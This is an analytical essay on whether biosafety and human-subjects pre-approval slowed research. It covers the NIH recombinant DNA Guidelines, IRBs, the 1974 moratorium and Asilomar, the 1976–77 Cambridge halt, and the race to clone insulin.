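# Whether biosafety and human-subjects pre-approval slowed scientific research

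## What pre-approval is and how a slowdown can be measured

Pre-approval, or prior review, is a rule that a study may not start until a named body has permitted it. Two systems of pre-approval have governed much of biomedical research since the 1970s. Biosafety review covers experiments that could release something harmful from a laboratory, and human-subjects review covers studies that could harm, deceive or expose their participants. Researchers disagree about how much the two systems slow science, partly because of how the delay is measured. The easiest number to get is the days a committee takes to decide, but that can be a poor guide to how much later the results arrive.

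### Biosafety review

Most US biosafety review happens inside the institution that wants to do the experiment. Its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews experiments with recombinant DNA and other biological hazards. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources and that can replicate in a living cell. IBCs apply the NIH Guidelines, first issued in 1976 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research. An institution that takes any NIH money for recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA work must apply the Guidelines to all its work of that kind, including projects that someone else pays for.

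Whether the Guidelines cover an experiment depends more on the technique than on the danger. A biologist who grows an unmodified pathogen is outside them (though other safety rules may apply), while one who splices a gene into it is usually covered. The April 2024 text sorts experiments into six categories, which require very different levels of approval (NIH, 2024). Giving a microbe a drug-resistance trait that it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could weaken control of a disease, requires approval from both the NIH Director and the IBC, after at least 15 days of public comment. Cloning the genes for the most lethal toxins, such as botulinum toxin, requires approval from NIH's policy office and the IBC. For gene transfer into human participants, and for most genetic modification of pathogens, the IBC is the only biosafety body that has to agree. In the second-lowest category,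 researchers only have to notify the IBC as they start, and in the lowest they don't have to do anything. A good deal of the research covered by the Guidelines can therefore start without waiting for approval.

For decades, a national panel called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) also advised NIH on the Guidelines and on individual experiments. NIH's *Notice Pertinent to the April 2002 Revisions* (2002) still lists RAC review as a condition for the top category, but the 2024 text does not.

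Researchers who start recombinant work without approval put their institution's NIH funding at risk. NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant work at the same institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH's prior approval for any or all of its recombinant projects. *Federal Regulations*, William & Mary's guide for its own staff, lists failure to obtain IBC approval among the violations that an institution has to report.

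The system began with scientists' own worries. In 1973 researchers moved antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking for a moratorium, an agreed halt to a class of experiments. A conference at Asilomar, California, recommended in February 1975 that the work go ahead under strict rules, and NIH issued the Guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

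NIH now intends to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) opened a draft successor to public comment until October 19, 2026. In slides from June, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the fall. The draft would extend review to unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions, and would drop genetically modified plants. It would also let one or a few IBC members approve listed low-risk experiments for the whole committee, which the present rules forbid, according to a side-by-side comparison by NIH (2026). A separate July 2026 policy bans federal support for the most dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait) and creates a separate federal review board (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

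### Human-subjects review

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on human subjects. Their British and European counterparts are research ethics committees (RECs), and "ethics board" is a general term for both. IRBs that review federally funded research apply the Common Rule, a policy that US agencies first published together in 1991. The US health department (HHS) counts 20 agencies that follow or intend to follow the revised version. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates.

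The definitions that trigger review are broad. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which contains the text of the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It involves human subjects if the investigator gets information or samples by intervening or interacting with living people, or uses private information that can identify them. Talking to someone counts as interaction, so an interview study meets the definition, as a surgical trial does. The rule exempts many harmless cases, including most anonymous surveys and brief, painless behavioral experiments with consenting adults. Certain studies of minimal risk, meaning no riskier than daily life or routine examinations, can go through an expedited procedure. Everything else goes to a meeting of the review board, which has at least five members,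 including a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, refuse it or require changes.

No covered study may begin until the institution has certified the IRB's approval. Agencies may not spend federal money on research that breaks the rule, can suspend or end their support, and may count the failure against the researchers in later applications. An IRB can also suspend or terminate its approval of a study that departs from the board's requirements or has led to unexpected serious harm, and it must report doing so. Both systems are therefore enforced mainly through funding. A company that takes no federal funds and tests nothing that the FDA regulates can fall outside both, which will matter for finding a comparison group.

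Ethics review arose in response to the abuse of research subjects. *Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers* traces research ethics committees (RECs) to the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the Surgeon General called in 1966 for independent review before projects began, but serious violations continued, according to *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form*. In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, whose researchers had withheld known treatments from hundreds of Black men with syphilis for 40 years. Federal regulations followed on May 30, 1974, and *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* dates the National Research Act to July 1974, the same month as Berg's letter.

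### Four kinds of cost

Silberman and Kahn (2011) reviewed 52 studies of the burdens of IRB review, counting both the time and money people spend and the limits boards put on a study's scope. These burdens can usefully be divided further into waiting, paperwork, changes to the study, and studies that nobody proposes.

Waiting is measured in calendar time and paperwork in working time, and either can occur without the other. A form that takes an assistant forty hours delays nothing if the equipment is still on order, and a two-month wait may involve no work at all. Paperwork also has expenses that researchers don't see. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists staff salaries, fees, office space and training, and counts the hours researchers spend on submissions as an opportunity cost because they could have spent them on something else.

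Changes to a study are harder to score, because some of them, such as a clearer consent form, benefit the participants, which is the purpose of review. But Silberman and Kahn found that boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions. When two boards' requests conflict, at least one board is probably asking for something the participants don't need. Studies that nobody proposes are even harder to count, because a researcher who expects trouble and picks another topic leaves no record.

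All four appear in a UK survey from 2021. Snooks, Khanom and colleagues (2023), in *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, asked health services researchers open questions about the approvals they need. Of more than 500 comments on how approvals affected research, 300 concerned delay and about 75 concerned research that approvals had changed or deterred; some respondents said they avoided studies with patient contact for this reason. On a separate question about problems, 103 of 684 comments described laborious or repetitive procedures. The comments came from 252 people who chose to reply to an invitation sent to thousands, so the counts show what annoys researchers but don't measure how much time they lost. The breakdown is more useful than the totals. Of 141 complaints about lengthy processes, only 49 concerned ethics review. The other 92 concerned research governance,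 such as permissions from hospitals, and rules on data, which reforming ethics boards would not change.

Silberman and Kahn used the word "burden" only for demands on research that gave participants no extra protection. They concluded that there was enough evidence to show that such a burden exists but not enough to estimate its size, except for studies in which several local boards review the same project.

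### Why turnaround time is not delay

Turnaround time is the number of days from submission to decision, including days spent waiting for the researcher's answers. Suppose a board asks a question on day 10, gets its answer on day 40 and approves the study on day 45. The turnaround is 45 days, and for 30 of them the board was waiting for the researcher. (If the question was pointless, one might fairly charge those 30 days to the board anyway.)

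Researchers can also do other work before approval. An agency can award a grant before an IRB has reviewed the project if the human-subjects work depends on first finishing an instrument, an animal study or the purification of a compound. Researchers only need approval before they involve people. NIH likewise defines the "initiation" of an experiment as the moment when recombinant molecules enter an organism, cell or virus, so hiring, ordering and design can go ahead earlier.

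A study in a British hospital needs ethical approval, clearance for its use of data, and confirmation that the site has the capacity to run it. If ethics review takes 60 days and the hospital's own checks take 90, and the two run side by side, abolishing ethics review would not make the study start any sooner. Delay is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the review. Researchers would still have written protocols, and many institutions would presumably have kept some kind of check for fear of lawsuits or scandal.

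This distinction matters in a 2026 dispute. Joshua Pearce of Western University in Ontario had argued that ethics review delays trials and so costs lives, and Min-Fu Tsan objected that there was no data showing such delay. In reply, Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, cited a stroke trial with a median of 784 days between the first submission to a regulator and the opening of a site, and a project that cut IRB turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. Pearce took the second result as direct proof that boards cause delay. It does prove that boards can decide faster, but whether any trial began 44 days sooner depends on what else that trial was waiting for. The 784 days include every regulator's work and whatever else a site needed before it could open, and Pearce accepts that IRBs are only one contributor. However, a shortage of good measurements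 is weak evidence that the delay is zero, and Tsan conceded that the older system might have caused some.

### A formula for added time

The points above fit into a simple estimate:

$$\text{added time} = N \times s \times w \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in a project that must happen one after another, $s$ is the share of those steps that need review, $w$ is the wait per review, and $u$ is the share of the wait that cannot overlap with other work.

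A three-year clinical trial with one 60-day ethics review can be treated as a single step that needs review, so $N$ and $s$ are both 1. In the worst case, the team can do nothing useful while it waits, so $u$ is also 1. The review then adds 60 days to about 1,095, or roughly 5%. If the team can fill half the wait with work it had to do anyway, the review adds less than 3%.

It is often more useful to have the slowdown as a fraction of the project's length. If each step takes $d$ days, the project takes $N \times d$ days without review, and dividing gives

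$$\text{fractional slowdown} = \frac{s \times w \times u}{d}$$

The number of steps cancels out, so the slowdown depends on how long the wait is compared with the step it holds up. Suppose a laboratory project consists of twelve month-long experiments in sequence, a quarter of which need fresh approval. If each approval takes 30 days and half of that wait can't overlap with other work, review adds 12 × 0.25 × 30 × 0.5 = 45 days to a 360-day project, or 12.5%. The wait per review is half that of the trial, but the slowdown is more than twice as large because the steps are short. The same committee could therefore cause a very different slowdown in a field whose experiments last hours or days, such as machine learning. NIH's draft biosafety policy would raise $s$ by widening the trigger for review, but should lower $w$ for low-risk work by letting a single IBC member approve it.

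The formula uses averages, so it misses cases where long waits fall on the steps that can't overlap. It also counts every lost day equally, although a short wait can delay a project by a year if it makes the team miss a flu season or a grant deadline. A trial may need more than one review, since investigators must also get the IRB's approval for later changes. They can usually continue under the old protocol while they wait, so $u$ should be low for those reviews, but it isn't always zero. The formula covers only waiting. It includes paperwork only when the people filling in the forms would otherwise be running the experiments, and it leaves out studies that nobody proposes.

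### Ranking the evidence

The wait $w$ is the easiest of the four terms to observe. The overlap $u$ and the counterfactual are hard to observe, and types of evidence differ mostly in how well they let us estimate those two.

The first kind of evidence is the natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the review for one group of studies but not for a similar group, for reasons unrelated to the studies. The second group then shows roughly what would have happened without the change. A rule that applies only to federally funded research could provide one if privately funded studies are otherwise comparable, but often they aren't. Such cases are rare, and each shows the effect of only one change in one place.

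Before-and-after comparisons rank next. They follow the same boards or the same kind of study before and after a reform, using the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without it. They can't separate the reform's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months, such as staffing, software or the number of applications.

Administrative records, the logs in which boards enter their dates, record $w$ precisely but contain almost nothing about $u$. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analyzed approval times for 807 trials at five University of California campuses. All of these trials had been approved, so the data exclude projects that researchers withdrew or never submitted. Comparisons between boards can also mislead. *Improving the process of research ethics review* notes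 that boards differ in workload, staffing, and the quality and complexity of the applications they get, so a board may be slow just because its applications are messy.

Surveys such as that of Snooks and colleagues are less reliable than the records for measuring the length of a delay, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer and may blame the ethics board for a hospital's slowness. Anecdotes are the weakest evidence. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that review never holds up good research, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and smooth approvals rarely get written up.

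This order applies to measuring the size of a delay. Boards have no records of studies that nobody proposed, so for those, a mediocre survey that asks researchers what they gave up is more useful than a perfect log.

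## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments

Eleven American scientists signed the July 1974 letter, and the halt they requested lasted until the Asilomar conference seven months later. People now call it a moratorium, although that word does not appear in the letter. The halt had clear dates and applied to every laboratory at once, so its effect on the pace of research is easier to bound than that of a review committee.

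### The experiments and the feared hazard

By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at specific points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA with matching ends. A researcher could therefore splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they also copy the gene, making enough of it to study. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, led the 1973 work with antibiotic resistance genes.

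But in the gut *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. An escaped strain might spread drug resistance or a toxin, or carry genes from a tumor virus into people. Fear of cancer had already stopped one project. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's Stanford laboratory, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Berg to object. Berg was outraged at first, but he halted the work that December after consulting friends and colleagues, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast history with several of the participants.

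The evidence for a cancer hazard was thin even then. At a meeting in January 1973, experts reviewed the known viruses and found no proof that any of them caused human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, apparently without any change in cancer rates. Fredrickson, the NIH director who later issued the Guidelines, notes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that participants still wanted a fuller epidemiological study.

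### What the letter asked for

After Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974. They announced their conclusions at a press conference on July 18, and *Science* printed their letter on July 26. Cohen and Boyer signed it, as did James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

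In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or a toxin that their strain lacked, or a combination of resistances not found in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. They asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which became the RAC, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They accepted that they were postponing worthwhile experiments because of a risk that nobody had demonstrated.

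All other work could continue. Researchers could still clone frog or fruit-fly genes in *E. coli* if they considered the risks first, and they could study tumor viruses by older methods. The Science History Institute states that everyone at Asilomar had held off from recombinant DNA research for eight months, which makes the request sound much broader than it was.

Nobody enforced the pause. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists observed it universally, and the National Library of Medicine repeats the claim. Berg had led the committee behind the letter, and he and Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, helped to organize Asilomar. They cite no audit, so "universally" may mean only that nobody heard of a violation. High compliance is plausible, though. The field was small, and Cohen recalled that his plasmid was the only usable one when requests first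 came in, so researchers had to write to him and say what they wanted it for. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum pledging to stop type 1 experiments that he already had under way. Even the complaints suggest that scientists took the call for a pause seriously. Ephraim Anderson, a British plasmid researcher, protested partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, making it appear to ban his long-running work.

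### Asilomar: conditions in place of a halt

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met from February 24 to 27, 1975. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by excluding medical uses, commercial uses and biological weapons from the discussion. That left the question of which experiments could safely resume, and how. Working groups presented reports on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they and their universities could face lawsuits if anyone got hurt.

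The organizers wrote a provisional statement overnight, and the group had to leave the conference center by noon. Brenner asked for a show of hands on the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. The RAC held its first meeting the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

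The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched experiments to four levels of containment. The lowest, "minimal risk" (unrelated to the later human-subjects category of the same name), meant ordinary clinical-laboratory practice. The highest required air locks, showers and waste treatment.

| Experiment | July 1974 letter | Asilomar statement |
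|---|---|---|
| Joining DNA from bacteria that naturally exchange genes | Continue, unless it creates a new resistance or toxin | Minimal-risk laboratory, stricter if hazardous |
| Giving a human pathogen resistance to another useful drug | Stop, if the strain lacks that resistance | Moderate- or high-risk laboratory |
| Cloning toxin genes | Stop, if the bacteria lack the toxin | Still stop |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Stop | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, with some exceptions |
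| Cloning random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria |
| Cloning frog or fruit-fly DNA in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available |

Some of these conditions were stricter than the pause. In 1974 a careful researcher could clone random pieces of mouse DNA, but after Asilomar the same work required a special laboratory and bacteria that other scientists were still trying to develop. The conference also deferred cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing cultures of more than 10 liters that could make harmful products. Cohen compared the talk of safer strains to waiting for the Messiah. One participant complained that the conditions were a moratorium with no end in sight, since nobody could say when a weakened strain was safe enough.

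### What the pause cost

The vote at Asilomar came 224 days, or a little over seven months, after the press conference. (Fredrickson gives six months and the Science History Institute eight.) The seven people who met at MIT in April 1974 may have lost about ten months if they stopped at once.

There is no count of the laboratories that could have done the deferred experiments. The letter mentions only that "several groups" were planning recombinant work. The method was getting easier, since Mertz had cut the enzymes it needed from six to two, and Berg said that requests for the plasmid came by telephone every day. The Asilomar guest list is a poor guide to the number, because Berg chose the guests and included people who did no such experiments. The evidence suggests dozens of laboratories rather than hundreds, but that is a guess.

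There is also no list of the projects that waited. Curtiss's plasmids are one clear case. Others were the tumor-virus experiments planned by some of the scientists who had asked for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) describes these experiments as the same type that Berg had given up. Berg's SV40 experiment had been on hold since 1971, so the letter can't have caused most of its delay.

The 7.3-month halt would have lengthened a three-year project by about 20% if all of its work fell within the deferred types and the laboratory had nothing else useful to do. If the team could spend half of that time on work it needed to do anyway, such as mapping the virus, the delay would have been about 10%. Projects outside the two deferred types lost no time unless researchers were more cautious than the letter required. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the pause slowed progress only briefly,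 which fits the dates but isn't based on any measurement of output. The conditions that followed lasted much longer and, by Fredrickson's account, were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. The delay they caused should be counted under the 1976 NIH rules.

### The Cambridge halt of 1976–77

The next halt came from the city government of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there at containment level P3, the second-highest of NIH's four levels, which requires restricted access and negative air pressure. On June 8, 1976, the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, called public hearings and ended them by proposing a two-year moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city, according to the Science History Institute's *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025).

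The council instead voted five to four to ask for a milder measure, a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments at P3 and P4, the highest level, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, objected that recombinant work at lower levels was continuing at Harvard and MIT. Some student-newspaper articles describe a ban on all recombinant DNA research, but the city manager's instructions to the review panel, like *Current Opinion*, refer to P3.

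That panel consisted of local citizens. The city manager explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected a board of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and a board of supporters and opponents because each side would lobby the neutral members. He chose members including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a physician specializing in infectious diseases. They heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They unanimously recommended that P3 work go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some added requirements, notably that all P3 experiments use weakened bacteria.

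The halt ran from July 8, 1976, to February 7, 1977. The council extended it by three months in September, with the university scientists' agreement, and by 30 days in January, though Vellucci had wanted 90. It then voted nine to none to pass the panel's recommendations as the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment with weakened bacteria, and set up a city committee to review every recombinant DNA proposal.

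The seven months seem to have delayed research at Harvard very little, because its P3 laboratory didn't exist yet. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* in January 1977 that it would not be ready until May or June, and the city's committee was still inspecting it in October 1978. In the formula for added time, the share of the wait that could not overlap with other work ($u$) was close to zero. MIT had some P3 laboratories ready by January 1977, so it lost at least the final month, and possibly more, depending on when those laboratories were finished.

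The council's halt directly affected one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis, who moved his experiments to Cold Spring Harbor, according to McGinn's *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban* (1976). Maniatis said that staying would have caused insurmountable problems. The laureate, Baltimore, predicted that many top researchers would leave Cambridge, but the chairman of Harvard's biology department said he knew of nobody who would. Any exodus clearly didn't ruin the city, which later became a world center of biotechnology. Scientists now credit the hearings for that, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), though the claim is hard to check.

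Harvard's laboratory may have been a larger waste. By the time the university finished it, at a cost of $600,000, NIH was about to relax its rules so far that none of Harvard's planned recombinant experiments would need it, according to Chira (1978), in *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*.

### Why the 1974 pause stayed short

The 1974 letter set no end date. It called for a halt until someone had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. If it had required an evaluation, the pause might have lasted about three years, because scientists did not conclude until a 1977 conference in Falmouth that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous pathogen. But the letter also called for a meeting early in 1975, and the participants accepted containment instead.

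The pause's narrow scope probably helped too. Most researchers could keep working, so few had a reason to defy the request, and ending it didn't require proof that all genetic engineering was safe.

The organizers also wanted the research to resume. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, remembered participants lining up at the only payphone to tell colleagues which experiments to start. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since the organizers worked in the field they wanted to reopen. Science for the People sent an open letter to Asilomar asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The critics didn't know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before the conference and was furious.

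In Cambridge, the halt's expiry date seems to have mattered more than people's motives. The city's panel had no stake in the research, yet the halt ended after seven months because it would expire unless the council voted to renew it. By contrast, the 2014 US funding pause on some pathogen experiments lasted about three years. These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways.

### Participants who regretted it

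Watson had turned against the pause by the time of Asilomar. Singer asked him there what had changed since he signed the letter, and the conference tapes contain no answer. The reporter Victor McElheny summarized Watson's argument as saying that nobody should write rules about risks they can't put a number on. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", as quoted in the Science History Institute's magazine. Boyer came to think the scientists had "overreacted somewhat". Cohen said the signers had no data for such bold recommendations and that their concerns came "out of thin air".

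Berg and Singer agree that the people who saw no danger were right, since by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. They still defend the pause as a reasonable response to what people knew in 1974. Fredrickson went further and argued that a fair judgment must ignore both the harms that never appeared and the benefits that did. That seems right for judging the decision, but not for estimating how much the pause set back research.

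A more practical disagreement concerns the pause's political effects. Berg and Singer credit the scientists' openness with helping to avoid restrictive national legislation. Watson thought the affair had invited the "rotten mess" of hearings and bills that followed, and events in Cambridge give that view some support. Neither side can test its claim against a country that skipped the pause, because no country is known to have done so.

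## The NIH recombinant DNA rules, 1976 to the early 1980s

Singer recalled that the RAC spent about a year and a half turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. NIH released them on June 23, 1976, and acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that the scientists at Asilomar would have allowed the work under less strict conditions.

The rules took effect that day for NIH's own laboratories and for its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). At first they applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but Congress never extended them to private companies.

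### From a guess about danger to a set of conditions

Nobody had measured the danger of these organisms, so the scientists who designed the conditions ranked experiments by what they guessed might go wrong. They worried most about DNA from mammals, because it seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. They also worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up an organism's whole genome and clones random pieces without knowing what they do. Plans to make human insulin in bacteria raised the fear that if the altered bacteria got into people, the immune system might attack normal gut bacteria along with them (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

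The Guidelines translated these guesses into a required combination of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, described the physical levels in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983):

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
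| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory, plus special equipment |
| P4 | All work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind further barriers |

Biological containment, which Brenner had argued for at Asilomar, had three levels. The basic level, EK1, used the common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with a plasmid or bacterial virus from a specified list. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature or sensitive to sunlight and bile. They then had to send NIH data on how well the bacteria survived, and the RAC had to approve the result.

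Researchers also needed permission for the vector, the DNA molecule that carries a foreign gene into the bacterium. The RAC had to approve it and the NIH director then had to certify it before researchers could use it. NIH banned some experiments outright, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

### The insulin race and the San Francisco breach

In the 1970s, insulin for diabetics came from animals, and several laboratories wanted to make the human hormone in bacteria. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, compared the three main groups: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman's at the University of California, San Francisco, and Genentech, a company Herbert Boyer had founded in April 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. All three wanted the same product at the same time,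 so their choices show fairly well what the rules changed.

The university groups started with the rat gene. They extracted messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell makes, and copied it back into DNA that they could clone. The San Francisco group had a new plasmid, pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had built. It was easier to use than earlier vectors, and its designers believed it was less likely to spread between bacteria.

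At its meeting of January 15–17, 1977, the RAC approved pBR322 provisionally and asked for more data. Boyer telephoned the news to San Francisco, where Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory, heard it secondhand. Ullrich began cloning at once, although the NIH director had not certified the plasmid. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), Ullrich learned on February 4 that pBR322 was not certified but continued, and by March 2 he had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene. He destroyed the bacteria on March 19, after Rutter had spoken to NIH's deputy director. Ullrich then repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified on April 18, and the group announced its success on May 23 without mentioning the first attempt. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, revealed the breach on September 30.

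The researchers said at the time that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). By Cook-Deegan's dates, they destroyed it 43 days after realizing the error.

Cook-Deegan thinks the original mistake was honest. Peter Seeburg, another San Francisco researcher, made the same mistake while cloning the gene for rat growth hormone, and NIH's recombinant DNA office, which called itself "desperately understaffed", often gave its decisions by telephone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) suggests that ignorance of the rules was less innocent, citing an observer in Boyer's laboratory to whom it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Misunderstanding adequately explains the January experiments, but it can't explain those after February 4.

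The wait in this case can also be measured unusually exactly. NIH certified pBR322 on July 7, 171 days after the RAC's provisional approval. Ullrich's first cloning took about 46 days, so the wait was almost four times as long as the experiment it held up. Collecting safety data took up part of the wait, but after the data arrived in May, NIH took at least five more weeks to act on them.

The group seems to have lost only about ten weeks by switching to pMB9, since it reported finishing the second cloning three weeks after certification. Some people suspected that nobody could have worked that fast and that the published experiment had not happened as described. A federal judge in a patent case later questioned the findings of the 1977 investigations, and the university appealed the ruling. If the suspicion was right, a group that obeyed the rules would have lost more than ten weeks.

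The delay didn't make the research any safer in this case. The May data showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and Cook-Deegan considers the forbidden experiments technically safer than the permitted ones.

Harvard's group was slower, and the Crimson's report implied that following the rules was the reason. Stern's account suggests more ordinary reasons. A graduate student spent months practicing on a different gene because the insulin DNA wasn't ready. Gilbert replaced the student with a more experienced researcher, Lydia Villa-Komaroff, and within about six months the group had bacteria that made and secreted rat insulin. The San Francisco group had cloned the gene but had not yet got bacteria to make the protein.

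Paperwork clearly set back one Harvard laboratory. Charles Thomas of the medical school had served on the committee that wrote the Guidelines, though he considered the dangers imaginary. His recombinant DNA grants went on hold for five months after an environmental group found that NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the containment rules throughout.

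### Human insulin and the P4 requirement

The rules became a much bigger obstacle when the university groups turned to the human gene. Cloning natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and most suitable laboratories belonged to military biological warfare establishments. According to Time, NIH was still preparing two in Maryland in 1977, one of them a trailer behind barbed wire.

Gilbert therefore took a team to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, with help from Biogen, a new company funding the work. In the DNA Learning Center's interview clip *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying over with "essentially a laboratory in a kit" and working there for a month. The obstacle by then was the containment rule, not the moratorium cited in the clip's caption.

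The team thought it had found the human gene, but back home it discovered that it had isolated the rat gene again. Its glass plates carried traces from earlier experiments, as Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*. The rules probably made the mistake harder to correct, because the team had only one month at Porton Down and learned of the problem after leaving. At Harvard it could have cleaned its equipment and tried again.

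Ullrich had a similar experience. The drug company Eli Lilly, which was now funding the San Francisco group, arranged for him to clone human DNA at its facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. He failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey. The rules are more to blame here, since without them he would have had no reason to travel.

Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene from chemicals. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for the gene to be made by Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, experts in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles. By Stern's account, the Guidelines did not cover the cloning of synthetic DNA, so the company could work in a leased warehouse with minimal precautions. The partners first used bacteria to make somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin, in August 1977. They announced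 human insulin in September 1978 (The Harvard Crimson, 1978), and it became the first commercial health product of recombinant DNA, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

There is good evidence that the rules affected Boyer's choice of synthetic DNA. Yi writes that Boyer was reluctant to work in a P4 laboratory, and quotes Riggs as saying that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". But synthesis had other attractions. Itakura had cut the time it required from years to weeks. The university groups wanted to learn how cells read and regulate genes, which they couldn't learn from a synthetic copy, while Genentech just needed the hormone. Riggs and Itakura also wanted to make somatostatin for their own reasons, and had asked NIH to fund the project, but NIH refused. The rules probably tipped Boyer's decision, but synthesis would have been an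 option without them.

The NIH rules can't have delayed human insulin by much. Harvard researchers did not get bacteria to make rat insulin until the first half of 1978, so the same method would probably not have produced the human hormone much before Genentech did, even without the P4 requirement. As late as 1977, the president of Cetus, a rival company, predicted that human insulin from bacteria was at least five years away. The rules did more to slow the study of natural human genes, because researchers could not use synthetic genes instead.

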